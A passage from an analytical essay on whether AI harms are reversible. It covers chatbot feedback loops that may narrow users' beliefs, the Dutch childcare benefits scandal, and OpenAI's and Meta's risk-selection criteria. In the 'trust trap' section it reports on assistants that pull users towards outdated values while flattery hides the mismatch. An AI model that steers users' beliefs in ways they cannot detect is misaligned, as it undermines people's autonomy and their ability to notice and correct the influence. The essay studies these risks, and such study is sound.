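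Real people would find it harder to recover, because few remember which of their opinions came from their own experience. The model also assumes that there is a true answer that people can measure. Ann can go back and look at the bridge, but she can't measure whether her country should allow assisted dying. People may have no steady supply of outside evidence to correct their moral values.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

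Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with the small model GPT-4.1 Nano to see how the loop might work with opinions. Each simulated person held a view on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, which could see the group's views, and then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. On whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, views started in two camps, averaging near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

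The instructions probably explain part of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Nobody received new evidence about the topic. The result shows that such a loop can erase disagreement among copies of one LLM, which is weak evidence about people.

The study of real users is more informative. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations in which 167,062 people used ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with general topics at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. For their main measure of diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. Diversity is 1 if that branch is typically the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts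 are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a typical shared branch of 1,000 concepts gives a diversity of 0.5. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

For these concepts, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5, so there was no consistent decline. The stronger evidence comes from the website's switches to newer versions of the same model. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches with enough data.

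Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users. They controlled for each user's identity and language, the date, the length of conversations, how far along users were in their time on the site, and a gap of several months in the GPT-4 data. All six diversity measures fell with each update, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The changes were small. On the main measure, each update was associated with a fall of about an eighth of the typical unexplained variation in a user's readings. One of the two significant falls, in the spread of topics, is equivalent to about 10% fewer equally common topics per update, assuming the measure uses natural logarithms.

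The drop in diversity has several other possible explanations. A new version might be better at particular tasks and attract more conversations about them. People may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The analysis shows when users' messages changed, but not whether the model had learned from its users or simply behaved differently. Most importantly, the study measures which subjects people raised, and someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

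### An assistant that fits too well

In July 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described a related trap that doesn't require anyone to agree with anyone else. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values. The assistant pulls the user towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date, while experience pulls the user towards the values that work best in current conditions. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user falls behind by

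*v(α + λ)/(λw)*

Here *α* is the assistant's influence, *λ* is how quickly it updates its estimate, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. Users can't see this lag directly. They decide whether to keep using the assistant by how closely it matches their own values, and the mismatch is *v/λ*. This doesn't depend on *α*, so users get no extra sign of a problem when a more influential assistant leaves them further behind. The paper calls this a "trust trap".

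The table uses the model's default settings for *v* (0.002) and *w* (0.05). Recovery time is again the time to make up about 63% of the lag after a sudden change in conditions, measured here in steps.

| Assistant's influence | Its learning rate | User's lag | Mismatch the user can see | Chance of using it | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 | – | – | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 46 |
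| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 99.2% | 238 |

A user in the third row is six times as far behind as someone without an assistant, but still relies on it almost all the time. Flattery makes a problem even harder to notice. In the model, a mismatch of 0.5 normally reduces the chance of use to 29%, but if flattery hides nine tenths of the mismatch's effect, the chance is still 88%.

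In the equations, a whole society can also slow down. If institutions adjust to public opinion as fast as people learn from experience, a society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce. With the assistants in the third row, it changes at about 14% of that speed.

However, the basic equations have no point of no return. After a single change, users always catch up as long as they and their assistants keep learning, and someone who gives up the assistant goes back to a recovery time of 20 steps. One of the paper's simulations appears to leave a strongly influenced population trapped, but it ends only 120 steps after the shock. With the default learning rates, users would need 128 steps to make up 63% of the lag. Steps have no fixed length, but if each lasted a month, 128 steps would take nearly 11 years, which is a serious delay, though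 not a permanent one.

The trap lasts indefinitely only if the assistant never updates its estimate of the user's values. With an influence of 0.5, such an assistant would keep the user about 91% of the way back towards their old values for as long as they used it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes weakening the assistant's influence when users fall behind, while updating its estimate of their values faster. To measure how far behind users are, a developer would have to decide which values suit current conditions.

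The trust trap also shows a gap in how Qiu and colleagues measure lock-in. If assistants held their users to different past views, the population would stay as diverse as before, but each person would find it harder to change. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models how writers and LLMs adapt to each other, examines when personalised assistants can preserve differences between writers. Personalisation might therefore stop everyone from sounding the same but make the trust trap worse.

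### Whether the effect outlasts the use

Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write eight-sentence stories and offered some of them ideas from an LLM. The ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they describe the same pattern across several kinds of creative task.

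Using AI may also change the position people take. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use an LLM. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the LLM, so people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. An essay that takes no side also doesn't prove its writer has no view. The result is still hard to reconcile with the simulated Reddit debates, where opinions moved to an extreme. AI could narrow debate by making people either more neutral or more certain.

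Abdulhai and colleagues also had LLMs from three companies revise 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. All three shifted the essays' meaning in a similar direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. If this is typical, switching to another company's chatbot may do little to restore variety. But much of the change may be in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which LLMs made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

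Recoverability depends largely on what happens when people stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks for a week and gave about half of them ChatGPT for five days. The ChatGPT group's work improved while they had it, but the improvement disappeared when they lost it. Thirty days later, working without AI, they still had ideas that were more alike than the other group's (average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33), although the two groups had been almost equal at the start. This is the best evidence that the narrowing of ideas can persist, but it comes from one short task about uses for a sponge, with about 30 people in each group.

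A larger experiment found little sign of narrowing, even while students were using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. In the essays of students allowed to use AI, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher, but these essays were no more alike than the others. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the difference in flagged text had disappeared. The students who had used AI also did better on an unaided test.

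The two experiments' results may both be right, since five days of practice could form habits that 35 minutes cannot. Neither is much evidence about the effects of using a chatbot every day for ten years. Both also measure how AI affects people but leave out the other half of the loop, in which developers train new models on what those people write. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the full loop as unstudied. It adds that AI may already have influenced people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Developers therefore couldn't fix the problem just by removing AI-generated text from their training data.

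### What could pull beliefs apart again

People check facts, and LLMs can learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues mention that both work against lock-in, but leave open whether they outweigh the loop. AI can also weaken false beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This shows that chatbots can help people escape entrenched beliefs, and that the opinions people take from chatbots can last.

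People's reactions to AI may also limit its influence. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling feedback from self-negating feedback, in which people respond to a prediction in ways that stop it from coming true. Writers who notice that everyone sounds the same, for example, have a reason to change how they write. At least some people do notice AI's effect on their own writing. In the essay experiment, heavy users were more likely to report that their writing was less creative and no longer in their own voice.

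Rival AI systems offer limited protection against reinforcing false beliefs. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) tested groups of LLMs that could see each other's answers. Groups that started mostly right converged on the truth, but those that started mostly wrong became confident in the wrong answer. Combining different models didn't solve this, and the mixed group scored below its best member in every trial. Including people may help more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-writing experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

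New generations could also bring new ideas, though perhaps fewer if children learn from the same assistants as their parents. The Google DeepMind model omits this effect because its population never changes. Newer AI models might also produce more varied work. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) leaves open whether the similarity among LLMs is temporary or inherent in how they work.

Unlike an extinct species, a lost belief can come back, because people can find it in old books. In the late nineteenth century, activists revived Hebrew as an everyday spoken language after well over a thousand years. They succeeded because the texts had survived and enough people wanted the revival.

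### When nobody wants the old belief back

This kind of harm may remove the wish to reverse it. Most people who suffer a loss know that something is wrong, and their complaints put pressure on others to repair it. A user in the trust trap sees an assistant that matches their values almost perfectly, so they have no reason to complain. Nobody would ask to restore the earlier state, even though doing so might be cheap and technically simple.

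Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that no harm has occurred. But it isn't evidence of harm either, because someone persuaded by a good argument also doesn't want the old belief back. Under the definition used so far, harm is irreversible if people can't restore the earlier state "or one as good". When a person's values have changed, they may disagree with their earlier self about what counts as good.

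*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on two philosophers' work on this problem. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand, so an assistant that holds them to their current values might prevent valuable growth. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose someone's past self would rate their old outlook at 80 and their new one at 40, while their present self rates them at 50 and 90. With equal weights, both outlooks score 65, so giving either self slightly more weight determines which outlook scores higher. The trust trap gives too much weight to the past self, as would someone who wants to reverse every change that AI causes.

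The Google DeepMind model avoids this difficulty by assuming that society is moving in the right direction, which the paper acknowledges may be false. If public opinion turned against basic rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values could protect those rights, so whether the mechanism is harmful could change from one decade to the next.

For factual beliefs, a better test is whether people would keep the belief after learning how they came to hold it. If Ann found out that the chatbot's opinion of the bridge came partly from her own remark, she would probably become less confident, because she would see that she had counted one crack several times, a mistake by her own standards. The test is less useful for values, since people can learn that their upbringing shaped their morals and feel no less committed to them.

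People are also more likely to keep wanting to reverse a belief when it has victims. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a population might converge on. Slaveholders could be content with it indefinitely, but the people they enslaved would not be. The hardest cases are those where the people who lose something are also the ones whose preferences have changed, as when a whole society gradually stops caring about privacy.

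Researchers could learn more by asking people to record their views and reasons before they start using an assistant, then taking it away from a random sample for several months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies, although in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Outsiders could use a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users. If people's views moved back towards the ones they had recorded, or if they were glad to have the choice again, the change would look reversible. Children who have always used chatbots will have no earlier views to record, so researchers would have to compare them with children who rarely use chatbots. This will become harder as that group shrinks.

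## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the distributional objection

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, in part because a computer model had given them high risk scores, and it demanded sums that many could not pay. The parents knew what they had lost and spent years asking for it back, whereas people whose values shift alongside a chatbot may never want their old views back. The Netherlands has since abandoned the policy and is compensating the victims, so anyone who ranks AI harms by whether society can recover would put this one near the bottom. The distributional objection is that such a ranking neglects harm to badly-off people whenever the society around them recovers.

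### How the score and the rules worked together

The childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, with the poorest families getting the most. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to repay part of it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) draws on reports by a parliamentary committee and the Dutch Data Protection Authority to describe how officials policed the scheme.

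From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to check applications. Its developers compared past correct and incorrect applications, and the model scored each new one on several dozen risk factors. The more an application resembled earlier ones that officials had marked as wrong, the higher it scored. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and passed the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who saw the score but not the reasons for it. The family's payments stopped during this review.

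One of the risk factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected this, and rightly, since the answer changed people's scores. A state may need to check someone's nationality to decide whether they qualify for a benefit, but the tax authority used it to predict who would make mistakes.

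The rules applied after a high score, not the score alone, bankrupted parents. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If a signature was missing, or a parent had paid their own share of the costs late, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. Parents with the fraud label who had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, also got a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Nobody checked whether it was true, and it barred them from repaying in instalments.

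Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year and forget to pay €100 of their own share. The state covers 96% of the poorer family's costs and a third of the richer family's. If it applied those percentages to what the families had paid, it would reclaim €96 from the poorer family and about €33 from the richer one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaims the whole benefit, which is €11,520 for the poorer family and €4,000 for the richer one. The same mistake costs the poorer family almost three times as much, and it has less money to pay with.

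The tax authority also had to reclaim enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive because it rewarded officials for reclaiming money whether or not the fraud accusation was correct.

### What the model did and what people did

| Step | Who or what decided | Effect on the family |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting an application for checks | The model, or officials searching by hand | Payments stop |
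| Labelling it as fraud | A civil servant | The family has to repay |
| Reclaiming everything over a small mistake | Officials and judges applying the law strictly | Debts of tens of thousands of euros |
| Refusing instalments | A fixed threshold that officials applied to everyone | The whole debt falls due at once |

Officials also singled people out without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, so more than 97% of them came under suspicion only because of their nationality. For two decades, the tax authority kept secret blacklists that included unsubstantiated tips. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score, so some officials' suspicions fed into the score that directed other officials to the same people.

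The dates also suggest that the model was not the main cause. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* places the false accusations between 2005 and 2019, so they began eight years before the tax authority adopted the model. The same rules would still have ruined families without it, though perhaps fewer or different ones. If the rules had been proportionate, the state would still have discriminated and wrongly stopped payments, but most families would have owed small sums. The law and its enforcement therefore account for most of the size of the losses, while the model and the searches by nationality had more effect on who suffered them.

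In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, spread the blame just as widely. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), concluded that all three branches of the state had failed to see the people affected and the law that should have protected them. The broadcaster EO reports that the inquiry held parliament jointly responsible for passing the bad laws behind the harsh policy.

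### What families lost, and how the policy ended

When the inquiry's chairman, Van Nispen (2024), presented its findings, he quoted a mother whom the tax authority had ordered to repay €125,000. Parents lost jobs and homes, and Amnesty International also describes mental illness and divorces. Some parents lost custody of their children. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 victims' children whom the authorities had removed from home between 2015 and 2021. When it later compared victims' families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made removals more likely on average. Debt may still have been the deciding factor in some families, but the count of removed children doesn't show how many.

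The number of victims is also disputed. IamExpat gives 26,000 falsely accused families, while the government has recognised over 43,000 parents as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of these parents were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If so, at most about 23,000 were. The ministry isn't asking for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about the problem, which delayed help for the real victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

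The policy ended in stages. The tax authority stopped using citizenship in its risk scores in October 2018, the year the scandal became public. A year later the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, gave up the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned.

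Compensation has taken longer. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and by February 2026 all of them had received a decision on their main claim, according to the government announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). About 7,400 parents had objections pending. They had received just over €40,000 each on average, but this often didn't cover the loss of a home or a job. By March, about 19,000 parents had applied for additional compensation and 3,300 had received it, according to *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). About 9,000 others were waiting for a committee that would have needed 15 more years to reach them all, so officials asked them to switch to a faster procedure.

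The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose to apply through SGH, a foundation that listens to each family's story before it calculates the damage. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). At 300 a month, it would complete about 4,500 claims in the remaining 15 months, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed. In October the responsible minister wrote to parliament again about speeding up the process (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

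### A country can recover without its victims

By any civilisational test, the Netherlands has recovered from this harm. Journalists exposed it, a court reversed its position, and voters could replace the politicians responsible. According to IamExpat's *Childcare in the Netherlands set to become more affordable in 2027*, the government also plans to abolish the benefit in 2029 and pay childcare providers directly, so that parents no longer risk having to repay anything. Although Parliament still has to approve this and public bodies can still choose whether to audit themselves for discrimination, the policy is clearly not locked in.

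The harm would still count as recoverable for the country if the state had never compensated the victims. Even 43,000 parents make up only about one Dutch household in 200, so the country's institutions and economy could recover fully while every one of those families stayed in debt.

Whether the harm to families can be reversed depends on what they lost. The state can return money, cancel debts and perhaps help someone buy another house, but it can't give a child a different childhood. A child who was six when the harshest enforcement began in 2011 was about 21 when the government finished its main assessments. Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion piece, describes evictions in which wedding and baby photographs ended up at the dump. These are what Sunstein would call unique losses, for which no sum is an adequate substitute. The piece also objects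 to fixed payments because they ignore how long people suffered. The minimum of €30,000 works out at about €41 a day for someone who spent two years in difficulty, and €5 a day for someone who spent sixteen.

One family's court case shows how a debt can harm people who never owed it. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, reports that the tax authority reclaimed or withheld over €200,000 from a mother, part of it correctly. She said that she lost her home twice because of the debts, which the state didn't dispute. Her compensation reached €197,092 in 2025, and she said all of it went on debts. Her three children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. A court in The Hague later held the state liable for the harm to the children as well, because the state had paid too little attention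 to their interests. The court called the case exceptional, and other children will have to prove their own cases.

### Small chances against certain losses

Ranking harms by permanence can also give a small chance of a lasting loss more weight than a guaranteed harm to people who are badly off. Suppose a government can spend a sum either on saving 1,000 families from ruin or on reducing the chance of a permanent global dictatorship by one in a billion. If the dictatorship would ruin the lives of 10¹⁵ future people, the second project spares a million of them in expectation. Anyone who decides by adding up expected harm will therefore choose it over saving the families.

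The philosopher Emma Curran rejects this kind of addition. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022) considers moral theories that compare one individual's complaint with another's, and limit or forbid adding up small complaints to outweigh a large one. A mother who will certainly lose her home has a very strong complaint, while each future person in the example can complain only about losing a one-in-a-billion chance of a better life. On these theories, the mother's complaint outweighs theirs, however many future people there are.

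A well-known drawback of this way of judging is that it seems to favour saving one trapped miner over a safety measure that spares a million people a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, although the measure would save about 100 lives. Its defenders can reply that we should look at how things will turn out. Without the measure, some people will almost certainly die, and each of them will have as strong a complaint as the miner. Curran argues that longtermists can't use this reply, because a catastrophe hits everybody or nobody. In the example, there is still only a one in a billion chance that the project helps anyone.

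Her argument works best against individual projects with a tiny chance of success. If a government could cut the risk of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points, each future person would have a much more serious complaint, and many theories would let such complaints add up. Her objection is therefore to relying on tiny probabilities, whether or not the harm is permanent. Each Dutch family that claimed the benefit also faced only a risk of harm beforehand, but that risk was perhaps a few per cent. Someone who thinks that any number of small complaints can add up will reject her premise, but will then have to accept leaving the 1,000 families without help.

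### Who draws up the ranking

People who rank harms seldom suffer the harms they rank low. Few of the politicians who demanded toughness on benefit fraud risked losing a home over a missing signature. The parents who faced that risk couldn't find out how the model worked or, in many cases, what they had supposedly done wrong.

Critics of longtermism see the same pattern on a larger scale. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argues in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that almost any present suffering looks small to someone who measures it against humanity's potential over billions of years. Torres has also drawn attention to Beckstead's suggestion, in his thesis, that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have more influence on the future. This shows how a concern for lasting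 effects can favour people who are already well off, although other things are rarely equal, since saving a life costs far less in poor countries. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) that talk of distant threats draws attention away from the economic and political institutions that harm people now.

The objection also applies between countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North describe AI's risks in ways that ignore actual suffering elsewhere. It gives online misinformation in Kenya as an example of an immediate harm, but still warns against dismissing existential risk entirely.

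A ranking can be correct even if the people who made it are comfortable. Longtermists can also point out that future generations have less say than poor people today, since they can't vote, sue or testify. Both replies are sound, but neither makes the people who set priorities good judges of harms they have never experienced, so those people have a reason to ask the victims. In the Dutch case, families, lawyers and the national ombudsman had described the problem years before ministers admitted it.

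### Counting permanent harm to persons

Pols and Romijn hold that a harm is always irreversible *for* someone, so a ranking of harms by irreversibility can include permanent losses to individuals as well as to civilisations.

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, provide an established method for doing so. Under them, companies should judge the severity of harm by three tests. The UN human rights office explains that the third is whether those affected can return to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. This is close to the definition of irreversibility used so far, but it applies to the victims rather than to society. The principles address companies, not tax authorities, but the same tests fit the Dutch case.

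| Test | What it asks | The Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave is the harm? | Debt, eviction, illness, broken families |
| Scope | How many people suffer it? | Probably 23,000 to 43,000 parents, and their children |
| Irremediable character | Can they regain an equivalent position? | Usually for money, sometimes for a home, never for a childhood |

A harm can be severe because of only one of these tests, so a small number of victims doesn't excuse a company from acting. If it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms, or with those that would become irremediable if it waited. (The EU's AI Act also presumes that harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse.)

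The rule about delay would have helped Dutch families. In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The tax authority could have paused its collections for a year and checked the cases. Suppose a family will lose its home if it has to pay a €20,000 demand now. If the family owes the money, waiting a year costs the state about €600 at 3% interest. If it doesn't, waiting prevents an eviction that might do €50,000 of lasting harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the family doesn't owe the money. Applying the irreversibility criterion to the family instead of the country therefore gives a strong argument for protecting the family.

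But almost every serious harm leaves somebody with a permanent loss. If losses to individuals count, permanence alone can't rank harms, and the ranking must also depend on scale and scope. The Guiding Principles include all three tests but give no formula for combining them, so they provide no way to weigh thousands of ruined families against a small chance of a lasting dictatorship.

### Inequality that lasts

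Another reply is that entrenched inequality is a form of lock-in. A family in debt can lose its home, a parent who has to move can lose a job, and the children may start adult life with less money and education. The mother in the court case had her wages seized from 2017 until 2022, which left her €1,359 a month from gross pay of about €3,718. AI can add to this inequality. If officials check immigrants more often than other people, they find more mistakes by immigrants, and a model trained on those records may select even more immigrants for checks. If such inequality lasted for generations, a longtermist would have good reason to give it priority.

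The Dutch case only partly fits this description. Some families may stay poor for a generation, but the state dropped the nationality factor after several years, so the range of possible futures for Dutch society didn't narrow. The reply also makes a family's ruin matter mainly for its effect on later generations, so the ruin of a family that recovers after ten terrible years hardly counts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) has the same limitation when it presents today's harms as contributors to existential risk, as does Kasirzadeh's account of social harms as steps towards collapse. Both give good reasons to prevent such harms, but those reasons don't include the victims' own suffering.

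### Where the next euro goes

Longtermists can also say that their criterion only guides how to spend the next unit of effort, and that ranking a harm second doesn't deny its victims' claims. This is largely right for compensation. As the opinion piece in Joop argues, the Dutch state is returning money that it took unlawfully and paying for the damage it caused. It owes this to particular people, and a more cost-effective use for the money wouldn't excuse it from paying. A priority rule applies only to the resources left after such debts are paid.

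Prevention is different, because nobody is owed anything yet. Money for checking the next welfare algorithm competes with money for reducing lasting risks, and if every funder uses the same rule, work on the lower-ranked harm may never get more funding. Suppose a euro spent on lasting risks does 1,000 times as much good as one spent preventing another benefits scandal, and each doubling of spending on lasting risks halves the good that the next euro does. Funders would have to double that spending ten times, to about 1,000 times its present level, before the next euro should go to checking the welfare algorithm. The reply is convincing when the two harms are close in value, but not when estimates of the future's size make one of them look vastly more important.

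### Whether existential risk distracts people

Many critics make the more practical claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three preregistered online survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would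 matter.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

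In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third study, where there was an increase of 0.11 points. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about discrimination or job losses.

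They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but a regulator with 40 inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

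*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the distraction argument. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk brings hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of doom did attract investors, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected current harms as a result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the stronger claim that concern about one kind of AI risk usually supports concern about others. That is plausible for laws that require companies to test and document their systems, which can help with both discrimination and catastrophe, but less plausible for a fixed research budget. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how regulators and funders divided their staff and money before and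 after existential risk became prominent.

### What the replies leave standing

Counting permanent harm to individuals answers much of the objection that a country can recover even when the victims do not, provided that anyone who calls a harm recoverable also says who can recover from it. Curran's argument still has force where a project has only a tiny chance of preventing a lasting loss. The distraction claim is weak when applied to public opinion, and it has not been tested for institutions.

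None of the replies deals properly with a harm that is severe, temporary and concentrated on the poor. A poor family might lose ten years to a false debt and then recover completely. Its loss isn't permanent, doesn't lock in inequality, and may bring society no closer to collapse. Yet those ten years are worse for this family than they would be for one with savings, and most people would think this matters when deciding what to prevent. Irreversibility doesn't capture that difference, so anyone who uses it to set priorities must separately ask who will bear the harm and how well off they were before it.

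## How OpenAI, Meta and the EU use reversibility to select AI risks

Companies and legislators already use reversibility to decide which AI risks deserve special attention. OpenAI uses it to choose which dangerous capabilities to test for before it releases a model, and the European Commission must consider it before adding to the EU's list of high-risk uses of AI. Staff apply these rules to particular cases, so small differences in wording determine which harms they prepare for.

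### OpenAI's five conditions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI focuses mainly on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

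OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

| Condition | OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It is "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | A plausible account exists of how the capability would cause severe harm |
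| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with the tools of, say, 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harms at once, or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

In February 2025, Meta (2025) published a *Frontier AI Framework* limited to risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI adopted Meta's definition of the last condition almost word for word, crediting the framework in a footnote. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, similarly singles out some risks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) because their effects could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

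The two companies differ on how severe a harm must be. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with large, devastating "and potentially irreversible" effects, so irreversibility is part of two of its four conditions. OpenAI measures severity only by casualties and financial losses.

### Sudden, or beyond repair

Because of the word "or", a sudden harm meets the last condition even if it is fully repairable, while a gradual harm must be irreparable. A cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage in a weekend would qualify even if companies rebuilt everything within two years. The same damage spread over twenty years would not qualify if it were repairable. If the condition covered only irreparable harms, neither case would qualify.

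This asymmetry makes sense for a list of things to prepare for in advance, which is how OpenAI describes the purpose of its conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A company can safely wait only if a harm develops slowly enough to leave time for a defence and can be repaired afterwards.

That defence assumes the company can tell which gradual harms people will be able to repair. It is usually obvious whether a harm is sudden, but showing that a gradual harm is irremediable requires arguing that no feasible remedy will exist, possibly decades from now. Gradual harms are also more likely to fail the measurability condition. OpenAI would need a test that tracks the potential for the harm and can be run on one model before release. Nobody has such a test for the slow loss of human influence, which depends on how millions of people use many models over many years.

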